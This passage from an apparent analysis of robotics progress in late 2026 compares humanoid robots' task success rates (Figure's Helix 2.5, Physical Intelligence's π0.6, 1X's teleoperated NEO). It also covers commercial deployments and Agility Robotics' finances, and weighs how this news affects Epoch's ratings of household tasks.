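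The same calculation helps to interpret Helix 2.5's scores. Tidying had the lowest success rate, but the robot had to put away about 14 toys. If failures were independent, it succeeded with about 94% of individual toys, compared with 89% of individual towels. Zhao's company reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. That rate is per garment, as 极客公园 points out, while Figure's 62% is for folding four towels. By the same calculation, the robot from Zhao's company would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time. That is still far above Figure's rate, though differences in the garments and rooms could account for some of the gap.

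### Commercial robots in late 2026

Commercial robots can also recover with help from a person. In February 2026, shortly after Epoch's survey, Physical Intelligence described how two robotics companies were using its model π0.6. One robot at a commercial laundry ran autonomously 92% of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). One of the companies told Physical Intelligence that speed and reliability had improved with each new model, although the company still relied on people to intervene remotely.

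Some home robots depend much more on people. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that 1X now sells its humanoid NEO for $20,000, but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, so the skill it shows in customers' homes is largely the operator's.

Commercial use of robots has advanced further in factories than in homes. According to Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, Figure's robots helped build more than 30,000 BMW cars, and the company has since deployed 40 newer robots at the same plant. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, still sees a substantial gap between Figure's home demonstrations and dependable housework.

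The accounts of Agility Robotics give a rare view of the humanoid robot business. The company listed on Nasdaq on 5 November 2026. It had earned $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of the year, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Nine facilities had committed to using its robots, but customers had confirmed only one deployment. A single related party has ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, with deliveries due in 2027.

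Industry-wide sales figures can also mislead. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. Zhou thinks that only a few thousand are doing useful work and that people bought most of the others for entertainment.

None of this autumn's news clearly changes any of Epoch's 14 ratings. Helix 2.5 strengthens the evidence that tidying and laundry skills transfer to new homes, but Figure ran the tests itself, without customers, so that evidence leaves both tasks rated as validated in the lab. NEO's work does not count while a person controls the robot, and Epoch did not rate the factory work that Figure's robots do. GEN-1's 99% success rate at packing phones does not raise the rating for precise insertion, because that task requires handling unfamiliar objects.

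Laundry has the strongest case for a higher rating, based on older evidence. DYNA's towel folding and the work of the robot at the commercial laundry are both real but limited in scope, which fits Epoch's definition of a pilot deployment. To reach that level on Epoch's laundry task, robots would also have to fold the full range of ordinary clothes for customers.
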